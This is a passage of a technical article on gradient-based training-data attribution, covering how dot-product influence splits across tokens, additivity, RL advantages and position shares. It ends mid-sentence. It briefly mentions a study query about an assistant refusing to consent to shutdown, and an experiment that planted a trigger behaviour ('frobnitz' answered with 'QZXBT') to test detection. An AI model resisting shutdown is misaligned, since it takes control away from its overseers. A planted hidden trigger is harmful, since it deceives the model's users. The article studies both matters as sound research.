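# Adding up gradient-similarity influence across tokens, and where the sum fails

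## What does it mean for influence to add up over tokens?

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples made a model behave as it does. Many methods that scale to large language models compare two gradients. One describes how training on an example changes the model's weights, and the other describes which change of weights would make some behaviour more likely. An example scores highly when the two point the same way. The example is usually a whole sequence of text, often hundreds of words long. People who find a high-scoring sequence tend to want to know which words produced the score, and whether the scores of individual words add up to the sequence's score.

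### From next-token prediction to a training step

A language model handles text in tokens, units of roughly a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The chain rule of probability turns these into a probability for a whole text: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as an opening, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and "sat" 0.3 after "the cat". Then "the cat sat" has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, here −2.303 − 3.912 − 1.204 = −7.419. In general:

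log p(sequence) = Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens)

All of these probabilities depend on the model's weights. The gradient of a quantity with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the quantity changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. The token gradient g_t is the gradient of log p(token t | earlier tokens). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the sequence gradient g is the sum of the token gradients g_t.

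Training on the sequence moves the weights a little way along g, which makes the sequence more likely:

new weights = old weights + η g

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Textbooks usually write this step with a minus sign and a loss, which is equivalent because the loss is minus the log-likelihood. This is the simplest version of the step. Real training runs average the gradient over many sequences and usually rescale it before applying it.

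### Dot-product influence and influence functions

The behaviour to explain also needs a number. A common choice is the log-likelihood of a particular answer to a particular prompt. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used this choice for, among other things, an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. Call the number f and its gradient q, the query gradient. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats f as a straight slope near the current weights, gives its value after one step on the training sequence:

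f(after) = f(before) + η q·g + terms of order η²

The dot product q·g multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The middle term, η q·g, is the dot-product influence of the sequence on the query. If it is positive, the step should make the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A value near zero means the step moves the weights in directions that have little effect on how likely the answer is.

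*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, the method that made this score popular. In its idealized version, the model trains on one example at a time, and each example is credited with the fall in a test example's loss at every step that used it. These credits sum exactly to the total fall in that loss over training. But a step that uses a batch produces a single change in loss, which Garima and colleagues say there is "no obvious way to redistribute" among the examples. They instead divide the first-order estimate of the change, which is already a sum over the batch. The tokens of one sequence also share a step, and only the first-order estimate of that step's effect is already a sum over tokens.

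The estimate's accuracy depends on the size of the step. On a small digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate for a step and the actual change in loss. Their practical variant adds up dot products at a few saved checkpoints rather than at every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that this shortcut may reduce accuracy.

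TracIn uses gradients of losses, whereas q and g above are gradients of log-likelihoods. The difference flips the sign of both gradients, so it doesn't change their dot product. The test loss can also be replaced by any other differentiable target. For example, *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reinforcement learning, with the log-probability of an agent's action as the query.

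Influence functions are an older tool from robust statistics, and they answer a different question: how would the query have come out if the training set had lacked this example and training had run to its optimum all the same? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into deep learning. In the notation used here, removing one of n training examples changes the query by about

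−(1/n) q·H⁻¹g

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. Multiplying by the inverse H⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the rest of the data holds the weights firmly and stretches those in which it leaves them loose. This can change the verdict on an example. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful, for the unhelpful reason that pixel values are never negative. With it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. Forming and inverting H is hopeless for a large model, so Grosse and colleagues used a structured approximation to reach models of up to 52 billion parameters.

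### Why anyone would want token shares

A score for a whole sequence can be accurate without showing which tokens produced it. Grosse and colleagues therefore coloured the tokens in their most influential training passages to see when an update came from a single phrase or sentence. The attribution library dattri-LLM (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested on models of up to 110 billion parameters, can keep token positions separate in its gradients so that users can score each one.

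The need is greater in reinforcement learning, where the model generates a sequence, called a rollout, and then trains on it. Training multiplies each token's gradient by the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several rollouts for the same prompt, gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not that token affected the outcome.

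*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient scores can find the rollouts that taught a model a planted behaviour, answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training introduced the behaviour into a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and a bonus reward then reinforced it during the first 200 GRPO steps. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the boosted rollouts weakened the behaviour on all three random seeds, while leaving out as many random rollouts changed nothing, so the boosted rollouts were known to be a cause. Gradients of whole rollouts were poor at identifying them. After a correction for fluency, they ranked a rollout with the behaviour above a sibling without it 49, 62 and 63 percent of the time on the three seeds, where chance is 50 percent. The 62 percent fell to 53 on a fresh batch of samples from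 the same model.

The gradient of the trigger tokens alone did align with the behaviour on every seed, with cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. Nautiyal's explanation is that a few tokens carry the behaviour, and the other tokens in a long response outweigh them. The test was fairly easy, since the target was itself the gradient of "QZXBT" as it occurs in real responses. But using the same word did not guarantee alignment, as a target made by putting it at the start of a reply gave cosines near zero or below. Nautiyal calls the result a lead, not a validated method, and it is an open question whether it would carry over to a behaviour spread across a response, such as flattery.

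A second finding makes the rollout look like the wrong unit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the log-probability of each token before and after single GRPO steps. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own rollout's advantage. Their first-order account of the change in token j's log-probability is

(η/N) Σ_k A_k g_j·g_k

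where N is the number of tokens in the batch and A_k is the advantage weight on token k. This is dot-product influence with token j as the query, and each token in the batch, including j itself, contributes one term. A token can lose probability in a successful rollout because the other terms outweigh its own.

*Bayesian influence functions* replace the dot product with a covariance. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) scores a pair of tokens by how their losses vary together as the weights vary at random. These scores also add up over tokens, because the covariance of two sums equals the sum of the covariances between their terms. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead takes the absolute difference between a training token's log-likelihoods under two updated copies of the model. This is a sensible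 way to find the striking part of a passage, but it discards the sign, so opposing influences can't cancel when the scores are summed.

### Three senses of additivity

A simple example has a model with two weights and a training sequence with two predicted tokens. The token gradients are g_1 = (3, 0) and g_2 = (1, 2), the query gradient is q = (1, 2), and the learning rate is 1. The sequence gradient is g = (4, 2), so the sequence's score is 1×4 + 2×2 = 8. Token 1 has a share of 1×3 + 2×0 = 3, and token 2 has a share of 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. The learning rate of 1 is unrealistic but simplifies the arithmetic. At 0.01, the total would be 0.08, a rise of about 8 percent in the probability of the answer.

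Here, dropping a token means removing its term from the loss but leaving the text unchanged, so every other token keeps its context. (Deleting the word from the text would also change the context for later predictions.) Grosse and colleagues define the erasure of an output token this way, and Cheng and colleagues did it in real updates. They removed a set of tokens from the loss, took the step, and compared a chosen token's log-probability with its value after the full step. When they removed random tokens, the log-probability was higher after the full step about half the time. When they removed copies of the chosen token that the model had predicted with low confidence, it was higher after the full step about 75 percent of the time, so those copies had been raising the token's log-probability.

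"Influence adds up over tokens" can now mean any of three things.

The sum property holds when the token shares add up to the sequence's score. For example, it holds if a sequence's two tokens have shares of 3 and 5 and its score is 8. We can check it by adding the shares, without removing any data.

Removal additivity holds when the effect of dropping several tokens equals the sum of the effects of dropping each alone. In the example, dropping token 1 leaves a step along (1, 2) and lowers the score by 3, to 5. Dropping token 2 lowers the score by 5, to 3. Dropping both leaves no step and lowers the score by 8, the sum of the two separate effects. This claim is only about what happens under different training steps and does not involve shares.

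Shares are independent when each token's share stays the same no matter which other tokens we drop. Token 2, for example, has a share of 5 with or without token 1, because dropping token 1 changes neither q nor g_2.

The plain dot product has all three properties, which makes it easy to take them for one. Small changes to the example pull them apart:

| Case | Shares | Sum property | Removal additivity | Independence of shares |
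|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, q = (1, 2) | 3 and 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Same scores, total split equally | 4 and 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Dot product without its sign, q = (1, −2) | 3 and 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Either token alone has the full effect of 8, total split equally | 4 and 4 | yes | no | no |

An equal split gives tokens 1 and 2 a share of 4 each, which add up to the sequence's score of 8. These shares are wrong because dropping token 1 lowers the score by 3, not 4, and token 2's share then rises from 4 to 5. With the query (1, −2), the signed shares are 3 and −3, so the sequence's score is 0, but their absolute values sum to 6.

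In the last row, dropping either token changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce the whole effect, but dropping both removes all 8. The shares of 4 and 4 still sum to 8, even though neither predicts what happens when its token is dropped. A first-order estimate of a single plain step can never produce such a case, but longer training can. Garima and colleagues describe a similar case among training examples, where deleting one of two near copies is likely to have no effect even though the copies together matter. They took this as a reason to prefer explaining how the loss changes during training over predicting the effect of a deletion. But someone who intends to delete data still needs that prediction.

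If each token's share stays the same when other tokens are dropped, and the shares of the remaining tokens always sum to their score, then removal additivity follows. The score of any subset is then a sum of fixed shares, so dropping tokens subtracts exactly their shares from the score. Conversely, removal additivity guarantees that such shares exist, but a given method may assign different ones, as the equal split does.

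An estimate can also be additive when the quantity it estimates is not. The standard influence-function score for a group of training examples is the sum of the members' scores, so it cannot capture interactions within the group, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out. Detecting the resulting error requires comparing the sum with the actual effect of removing the group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison and found that the two correlated well across a range of datasets even where the errors were large, although its theory does not guarantee that the correlation holds in general. Summed scores may therefore rank groups usefully while getting the size of the effect wrong. But *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that, in linear regression, picking the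 examples with the highest individual scores can miss the most influential group, because members may amplify or cancel one another's effects.

These results concern whole examples, but the definitions apply unchanged to tokens once we choose when to measure the effect. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the ground truth as the final loss when one example is left out of one update, minus the final loss of the original run. The token version leaves out one loss term from one update. Measuring the query loss right after that update captures only the effect of that step, while measuring it at the end of the run also captures how later training changed that effect.

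## Why does the plain gradient dot product split exactly?

The proof takes three lines:

log p(sequence) = Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens)

g = Σ_t g_t

η q·g = Σ_t η q·g_t

The first two lines restate the chain rule and the sum of token gradients. The third multiplies out the dot product, because q·(g_1 + g_2) equals q·g_1 + q·g_2, and the same holds for any number of terms. Token t's share is therefore η q·g_t.

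The split is exact. The Taylor expansion is needed only when η q·g is used to predict what a training step will do, and that prediction can be badly wrong even though the shares still add up to it exactly. The only requirement on q is that it stays fixed. A q made of random numbers would split just as well, so shares that add up are no evidence that the query captures the behaviour of interest.

The other two senses of additivity follow almost as quickly. Keep the loss terms of some set S of tokens, drop the rest, and leave the text alone. The step then runs along the sum of the kept token gradients, and its score is

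F(S) = η Σ_{t in S} q·g_t

Removing a group of tokens from S lowers F by exactly the sum of their shares, which is also the sum of the drops from removing each token alone. This property is called removal additivity. The shares are independent because g_t depends only on the current weights, token t and the text before it, and dropping another token's loss term changes none of these. Recomputing the gradients after a step would break this independence, because the weights would have changed.

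### Longer answers and several checkpoints

The answer being explained usually has several tokens too. Its log-likelihood is a sum, so its gradient splits into one piece q_s for each answer token s, and the score becomes a double sum:

η q·g = η Σ_s Σ_t q_s·g_t

Each entry is the effect of one training token on one answer token. Suppose the query gradient (1, 2) of the running example comes from a two-token answer with pieces (2, −1) and (−1, 3). With a learning rate of 1, the matrix is:

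| | Training token 1, (3, 0) | Training token 2, (1, 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token 1, (2, −1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Answer token 2, (−1, 3) | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The column totals are the token shares, 3 and 5. The row totals show how much the whole sequence raises each answer token. Training token 1's share is only 3 because it strongly raises the first answer token but lowers the second, which matters if only one of those answer tokens shows the behaviour.

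TracIn sums dot products over several checkpoints, each with its own learning rate and gradients. The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can first total each token's shares across checkpoints. If a second checkpoint gives tokens 1 and 2 shares of 1 and −2, their totals become 4 and 3, and the sequence scores 7. The tokens' totals are independent of each other only if we keep the saved checkpoints fixed, since retraining without token 2 would produce different checkpoints.

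### Rewards, advantages and baselines

In reinforcement learning each token gradient carries an advantage, so the step is

new weights = old weights + η Σ_t A_t g_t

and token t's share is η A_t q·g_t. The algorithm computes the advantages before it takes the gradient and treats them as plain numbers, so the proof goes through with A_t g_t in place of g_t. It makes no difference whether the advantages are equal across a rollout, as in GRPO, or vary by token, or are simply wrong. An advantage of −0.5 on both tokens of the example gives shares of −1.5 and −2.5, which sum to −4. Advantages of 1 and −1 give 3 and −5, which sum to −2.

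Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive the same expression for whole solutions. Training on one solution changes the log-likelihood of another by the learning rate η times the advantage times the dot product of their gradients, plus terms of order η². Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, applies the expression to individual tokens and sorts them by sign. A token helps a correct answer when its advantage times the dot product is positive, and harms it when that product is negative. Tokens in a failed rollout have a negative advantage, so they do harm when their gradients point the same way as the correct answer's. Ren's formula also multiplies by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the rollout was generated. This ratio starts at 1 and is a fixed number at any given step, though clipping eventually sets some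 tokens' contributions to zero.

The advantage is usually a reward R minus a baseline b, often an average reward. Changing the baseline changes every share. With a reward of 1, the example's shares are 3 and 5 if the baseline is 0, 1.5 and 2.5 if it is 0.5, both 0 if it is 1, and −3 and −5 if it is 2.

Yet a constant baseline has no effect on the average update. At any position the model picks token v with probability p_v, so the average token gradient is

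Σ_v p_v ∇log p_v = Σ_v ∇p_v = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Multiplying by b leaves it at zero. With two options at 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the slopes with respect to the first option's score before normalisation are 0.2 and −0.8, and 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The baseline is there to reduce noise.

That cancellation happens over many samples, whereas token shares describe one actual batch, so the right baseline for explaining a step is the one the step used. But the sign of a share then depends on how the rollout compared with the others as well as on the token, and two runs with different baselines can give the same token opposite signs. GRPO's baseline isn't quite constant, since the group average includes the rollout's own reward, but the split is still exact. Including that reward multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts, before GRPO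 divides by the spread of the rewards.

### Scoring records and whole episodes

Two studies have used these dot products to clean the training data for PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate advantages, which can differ from token to token.

Hu and colleagues score each record, which consists of one action in one situation, its reward and its estimated advantage. Besides the action query, they use a query for overall performance, which is the average of log-probability times advantage over the current batch of experience. A record's score is the sum of its dot products with the query over one round of training. They stop at one round because later rounds train on data that the updated model generates.

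The lowest-scoring records tended to have bad advantage estimates. In a small grid game, many of these estimates had the opposite sign to a more careful estimate from repeated play. Filtering out low-scoring records let the agents match standard training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds, depending on the game. But removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because influence isn't additive across samples. Their scores do add exactly, so they must mean that the real effects of removing records don't add.

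For language models, they switch to scoring a prompt and its whole response. When used to make a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic, the filter removed about half the data and cut total running time to roughly a quarter.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) also scores whole responses, which it calls episodes. The query is the gradient of the ordinary supervised loss on a validation set of worked solutions. The method drops episodes with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gave statistically significant gains in 36 of 45 settings. Dropping half the episodes at random did worse, so the scores carry information. Among episodes with correct final answers, those with negative scores were more likely to contain flawed or skipped reasoning.

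An episode's PPO loss is an average over its tokens, so these scores also split by token. The loss includes a term for the critic's errors and a bonus for varied output, and their contributions to the gradient also belong to particular tokens. Filtering rollouts by their total score can discard useful tokens. With advantages of 1 and −1, the example rollout scores −2, so filtering would remove all of it, including token 1, which contributes 3.

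### The output-layer formula

We can write out the dot product of two token gradients by hand for one part of the network. At each position, a language model computes a hidden state h, which is a list of numbers. Its output layer, a matrix W, turns h into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

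Let p be the list of probabilities and y the token that actually came next. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits is

e = one-hot(y) − p

where one-hot(y) is a list with a 1 for token y and 0 everywhere else. This error vector is the gap between the model's prediction and a certain, correct one. The logits are W times h, so the gradient with respect to the entry of W in row i and column j is e_i h_j. Multiplying two such tables entry by entry and adding up gives

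Σ_i Σ_j (e_i h_j)(e′_i h′_j) = (e·e′)(h·h′)

where the primes mark the second token. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, state this as a lemma and multiply it by the two advantages for tokens from different rollouts. The hidden-state factor measures how similar the two contexts look to the model, and the error factor measures how similar the two corrections are. The inner layers add further terms that don't factor this neatly.

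Both factors are available after a forward pass over the text, so computing them takes little extra work. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of this with a related formula. It multiplies each error vector by the output weights, averages the results over a response, and rewards correct responses whose averages point in new directions.

Suppose that after some context a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1. The context is the same for all three, so the hidden-state factor is just the squared length of h, which we can set to 1. The pair terms are then:

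| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.14 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| dog | −0.36 | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| fox | −0.26 | 0.24 | 1.34 |

Training on "fox" raises the log-probability of "fox" almost ten times as much as training on "cat" raises that of "cat". "Cat" and "dog" lower each other's log-probability, as one would expect of competing tokens. But "dog" and "fox" raise each other's, because training on either takes so much probability from "cat" that the other gains as well. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) works through the case where M tokens are equally likely and all others have zero probability. In that case, the dot product for two different tokens is always negative, and the formula gives −1/M times the squared length of h. So two tokens competing for the same position can have influence of either sign, depending on the probabilities of the other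 tokens there.

### Why rare tokens dominate

The error vector has an entry of 1 − p_y for the token that came up, and its other entries add up to −(1 − p_y). *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) shows that the absolute values of the entries therefore add up to 2(1 − p_y), or 2|w|(1 − p_y) when the token has weight w. For tokens of equal weight, this sum is 90 times as large at a probability of 0.1 as at 0.99.

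Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict, so a few surprising ones can account for most of the total. For example, a response of 100 tokens might have 90 with a probability of 0.99 and 10 with a probability of 0.2. The values of 1 − p_y add up to 0.9 for the first group and 8 for the second, so the 10 surprising tokens account for about 90% of the total.

The effect depends on the model's uncertainty at a position as well as on which token came up. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that when the model samples its own text, the average of 1 − p_y at a position is 1 − Σ_v p_v². This is zero if the model is certain and close to 1 if it has many equally likely options. *GMTS* (2026) finds that the size of a token's gradient rises roughly in line with entropy, a standard measure of the model's uncertainty.

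Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, provide the most direct evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with GRPO and found that the gradient over all the model's weights, not only the output layer, was roughly proportional to 1 − p_y. They then took a single step on only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, which changed the model's probabilities in much the same pattern as a step on all the tokens. A step on only the tokens above 0.75 produced a quite different pattern. The probabilities of the high-probability tokens even changed more after a step on only the low-probability tokens than after a step on only the high-probability ones.

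In the full step, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with positive advantages and probabilities above 0.75 became more likely. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that many tokens move against their own advantage. Because these steps used plain gradient descent, the unmodified dot product correctly describes their effects to first order.

It is less clear whether the dominance is a problem. Yang and colleagues gave rare tokens less weight and improved on GRPO by 35.9 percent on the puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model. The Qwen Pilot Team gave them more weight and also got better results. The team also tried keeping unlikely tokens out of the rollouts. Even a mild filter, which sampled only from the most likely tokens making up 95 percent of the probability, hurt performance substantially. But filtering changes the text itself, so we can't infer from this result what dropping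 the same tokens' loss terms would do. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) describes both sides of the literature: rare tokens keep the model exploring, but their large gradients can overwhelm updates to common ones.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) explains a similar clash by how often each batch of rollouts is reused. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch, while Wang and colleagues, who got good results by training only on high-entropy tokens, made 16. Rare tokens dominate while the model is still close to the one that generated the text, but after enough updates clipping removes many of them and common tokens dominate instead. All of this is consistent with the arithmetic of gradient size. A token with a large gradient can move the model a long way, but its share also depends on whether that movement lines up with the query, so even a very surprising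 token can have a share of zero.

### Large shares that cancel

Rare tokens have large error vectors and the pair terms can have either sign, so a sequence can contain large positive and large negative shares that nearly cancel. This is more likely when a batch has both positive and negative advantages.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO's penalties on wrong responses can cancel most of the benefit to correct ones. They generated eight responses to each maths question, took a single update from the original weights, and measured how much more likely the correct responses had become. For some questions the gain was tiny, or the correct responses became less likely. Removing the penalties by setting the negative advantages to zero made the gains much larger on many of those questions. On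 one model, though, the gains on some questions were smaller without the penalties.

Deng and colleagues traced the cancellation to individual tokens with a score built from the output-layer formula. For each token in a wrong response, the score sums the error factor times the hidden-state factor over all tokens of the correct responses, which gives a column total of the token-pair matrix. High-scoring tokens were often words from correct steps, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in a question about odd primes. When they removed the penalty from these tokens, the likelihood of correct responses rose more than under GRPO on every question they plotted. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. A similar score, summed over whole questions, identified 50 and 60 percent of the ten worst-affected questions on two models, compared with 17.5 and 21.3 percent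 for a random ranking. These results are decent evidence that adding up pair terms carries some information about real updates, even with the inner layers left out.

Lin and colleagues use a simpler proxy for this interference, comparing hidden states without modelling the error factor. This comparison can put a likely upper bound on the size of a pair term, but it can't determine the term's sign. All three words in the table above share a hidden state, yet their pair terms differ in sign.

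Cancellation also makes it risky to report shares as percentages of the total. Shares of 103 and −95 add up to 8, as do shares of 3 and 5, but in the first case the first token would account for about 1,288 percent of the total. A 5 percent error in the 103 share, from a compressed or rounded gradient, would change the total by more than half.

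## Which token does each share belong to?

Suppose a model reads "the" and predicts "cat", then reads "the cat" and predicts "sat". The word "cat" is the target of the first prediction and part of the input to the second. A score attached to "cat" could refer to either role, because the gradient can be split exactly by target token or by input token.

So far each share has belonged to a predicted token, because g_t is the gradient of that token's log-probability. But a model applies the same weights at every position in the text, and attention makes the results at each position available for every later prediction. We can therefore also split the gradient by the position where the model used the weights.

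*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) derives both splits from one formula. It treats each position as having its own copy of the weights, differentiates with respect to each copy, and then sets the copies equal again. The gradient becomes a double sum, with one term for each pair of a position and a predicted token. Terms that pair a position with an earlier prediction are zero, because later positions can't affect earlier predictions.

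### The two splits in numbers

In the running example, let "cat" be token 1 and "sat" token 2, and let the two weights form a linear layer. At each position, the layer takes two numbers, called the activation, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) at "the" and (−1, 1) at "cat".

The backward signal is how fast a log-probability rises as the layer's output at some position rises. Multiplying it by the activation gives the gradient for the weights. Suppose that the output at "the" has a backward signal of 3 from predicting "cat" and another 3 from predicting "sat", and the output at "cat" has a backward signal of 2 from predicting "sat". With the query gradient (1, 2), the terms are:

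| | Predicting "cat" | Predicting "sat" | Position share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used at "the" | (3, 0), worth 3 | (3, 0), worth 3 | 6 |
| Weights used at "cat" | nothing | (−2, 2), worth 2 | 2 |
| Predicted-token share | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The columns add up to the token gradients (3, 0) and (1, 2), with shares of 3 and 5. The rows give shares of 6 and 2. Both pairs sum to 8, but "cat" gets 3 as a predicted token and 2 as a position.

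Even the signs can differ. If the backward signal at "the" from predicting "sat" were −4 and the activation at "cat" were (2.5, 1), both token gradients would stay the same, but the position shares would become −1 and 9.

The two splits agree in the output layer and in the feed-forward layer just before it, because nothing after those layers moves information between positions. The output-layer formula therefore gives the same numbers under either split, and only the labels differ. For example, the share for predicting "sat" is the share at the position of "cat".

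### Dot products from activations and backward signals

Real layers have many outputs, so the backward signal at position t is a list of numbers, b_t. If a_t is the activation there, the sequence's gradient for the layer's weight matrix is

Σ_t b_t a_tᵀ

where b_t a_tᵀ is the table of every entry of b_t times every entry of a_t. Each b_t already includes the log-probabilities of all tokens predicted at position t or later. If R is the query's gradient for the same matrix, the layer contributes

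Σ_t b_t·(R a_t)

to the dot product, and adding up the layers gives each position's share. Liu and colleagues use this formula for the token scores in dattri-LLM, so those are position shares. The formula also works when a curvature matrix has rescaled R beforehand, as it does for two of the three methods that they demonstrate on a model of 410 million parameters. They caution that the demonstration doesn't establish a token split for every method in the library.

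R is itself a sum over the query's positions, so the layer's contribution can also take the form

Σ_t Σ_s (b_t·b′_s)(a_t·a′_s)

where the primes mark the query. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, call this the ghost dot-product, because the program never builds the gradient matrices. In the output layer, b is the error vector and a is the hidden state, which gives the formula from the previous section. In earlier layers the pair terms link positions, not predicted tokens.

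One backward pass supplies the signals for a whole batch, since one sequence's activations don't affect another's loss. When Wang and colleagues scored the training data of a small GPT-2 model this way, training ran at almost its normal speed, and more than 30 times faster than with a separate gradient for each example. Tokens within a sequence aren't independent in this way, and backpropagation adds their signals together, so one pass gives the table's row totals but not its individual cells.

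The order of multiplication affects only how much memory and computation the calculation needs. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, by the rule that Wang and colleagues give, the pairwise form uses less memory up to about 2,900 tokens. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare computation instead. They estimate that the pairwise form takes less than building the gradients up to about 2,000 tokens if there is one target example, but only up to about 200 if there are ten. For longer texts they propose the form with R a_t, because its computation grows in proportion to the length, not its square.

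### Three ways to colour a passage

Grosse and colleagues developed both kinds of share for language models, along with a score for input tokens. Most of their coloured passages show position shares. To compute these, they first multiply the query gradient by an approximate inverse curvature matrix, then sum the shares over the model's feed-forward layers.

They warn that the colour in these pictures falls on the token before the one the model is predicting. If "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the highlighted word is "President". They also warn that a position's share depends on the whole sequence, through the earlier tokens that shape its activation and the later tokens that contribute to its backward signal. If attention gathered a sentence's information at a punctuation mark, for instance, the mark could get a large share even though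 other tokens mattered more.

Grosse and colleagues also learned little from whether a particular token's influence was positive or negative. One reason may be that a position's sign can come from a word much later in the text, as in the example above.

To get predicted-token shares, one could run a separate backward pass for each token, but Grosse and colleagues found a much cheaper way. The dot product q·g_t is how fast the query rises when the weights move along g_t. It is also how fast log p(token t | earlier tokens) rises when the weights move along q. So they shift the weights slightly along the query direction, run the training text through the model, and see how much each token's log-probability has changed:

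share of token t ≈ [log p(token t) at the shifted weights − log p(token t) at the original weights] / α

where α is the size of the shift. A forward pass at each set of weights gives the shares of all tokens at once. In the running example, a shift of 0.01 along (1, 2) raises the log-probability of "cat" by 0.03 and that of "sat" by 0.05, to first order. Dividing by 0.01 recovers the shares of 3 and 5.

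These estimates always sum to the change in the sequence's log-likelihood divided by α. This quotient approaches q·g as α shrinks, although a very small α increases rounding error. The unsigned scores in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* come from a similar comparison, so they belong to predicted tokens too.

Input tokens are harder to handle because it's unclear what removing one should mean. Grosse and colleagues considered zeroing a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it on entry to the model), but did not find this satisfying. The method they derive in detail multiplies the embedding by 1 + ε and measures how fast the sequence's influence changes with ε. Two backward passes, one at the original weights and one at the shifted weights, give this rate for every input token.

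These rates need not add up to the sequence's influence. Suppose the influence is 8 and is proportional to the product of two tokens' embedding scales. Each token then has a rate of 8, so the rates sum to 16.

The three methods highlight different tokens in the same text. For the prompt "Water is composed of" with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential passage for a 52-billion-parameter model was about hydrogen cars and contained almost the same sentence. The position shares highlighted "of", where the model predicts "hydrogen", though the word itself looks irrelevant. The predicted-token shares highlighted "hydrogen", and the input-token scores highlighted "water".

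One passage that was influential for the shutdown query describes a man facing a snake in the desert. In that passage, the position shares highlighted words such as "he" and "well", while the predicted-token shares highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink". Grosse and colleagues suggest that the alternatives can help identify the exact tokens that matter. That seems plausible, but the evidence is two examples judged by eye and not checked against retraining.

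### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

The two splits disagree because of the cells off the table's diagonal, where the weights at one position help to predict a token further on. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured how much this kind of training signal matters.

They pick one position and one layer, and sort the gradient by whether it passes through the model's internal state there. Of the gradient that does, the direct component comes from the prediction of the next token, and the pre-cached component, a term they take from Wu and colleagues, comes from later predictions. The shared component is everything that doesn't pass through the state. It can still change what the model computes there, because all positions use the same weights.

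A stop-gradient separates the components. This operation leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but blocks the backward signal through it. Let L_next be the loss on the next token, L_other the total loss on all other tokens, and a star the same loss with a stop-gradient on the chosen state. Then:

direct = ∇L_next − ∇L_next*

pre-cached = ∇L_other − ∇L_other*

shared = ∇L_next* + ∇L_other*

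The starred terms cancel in the sum, so the components add up exactly to the full gradient. In the running example, if the state is the layer's output at "the", the direct component is 3, the pre-cached component is 3 and the shared component is 2. These are the three filled cells of the table.

Rofin and colleagues used these components to explain a puzzle about OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states contain information about the whole board, including squares that make no difference to which moves are legal next. They trained a linear probe to read each square from the finished model, then repeated the training run with the same random seed and data order. At every step they calculated how far each component, after an adjustment for the Adam optimiser, moved the model towards its final representation of the square. The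 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals were:

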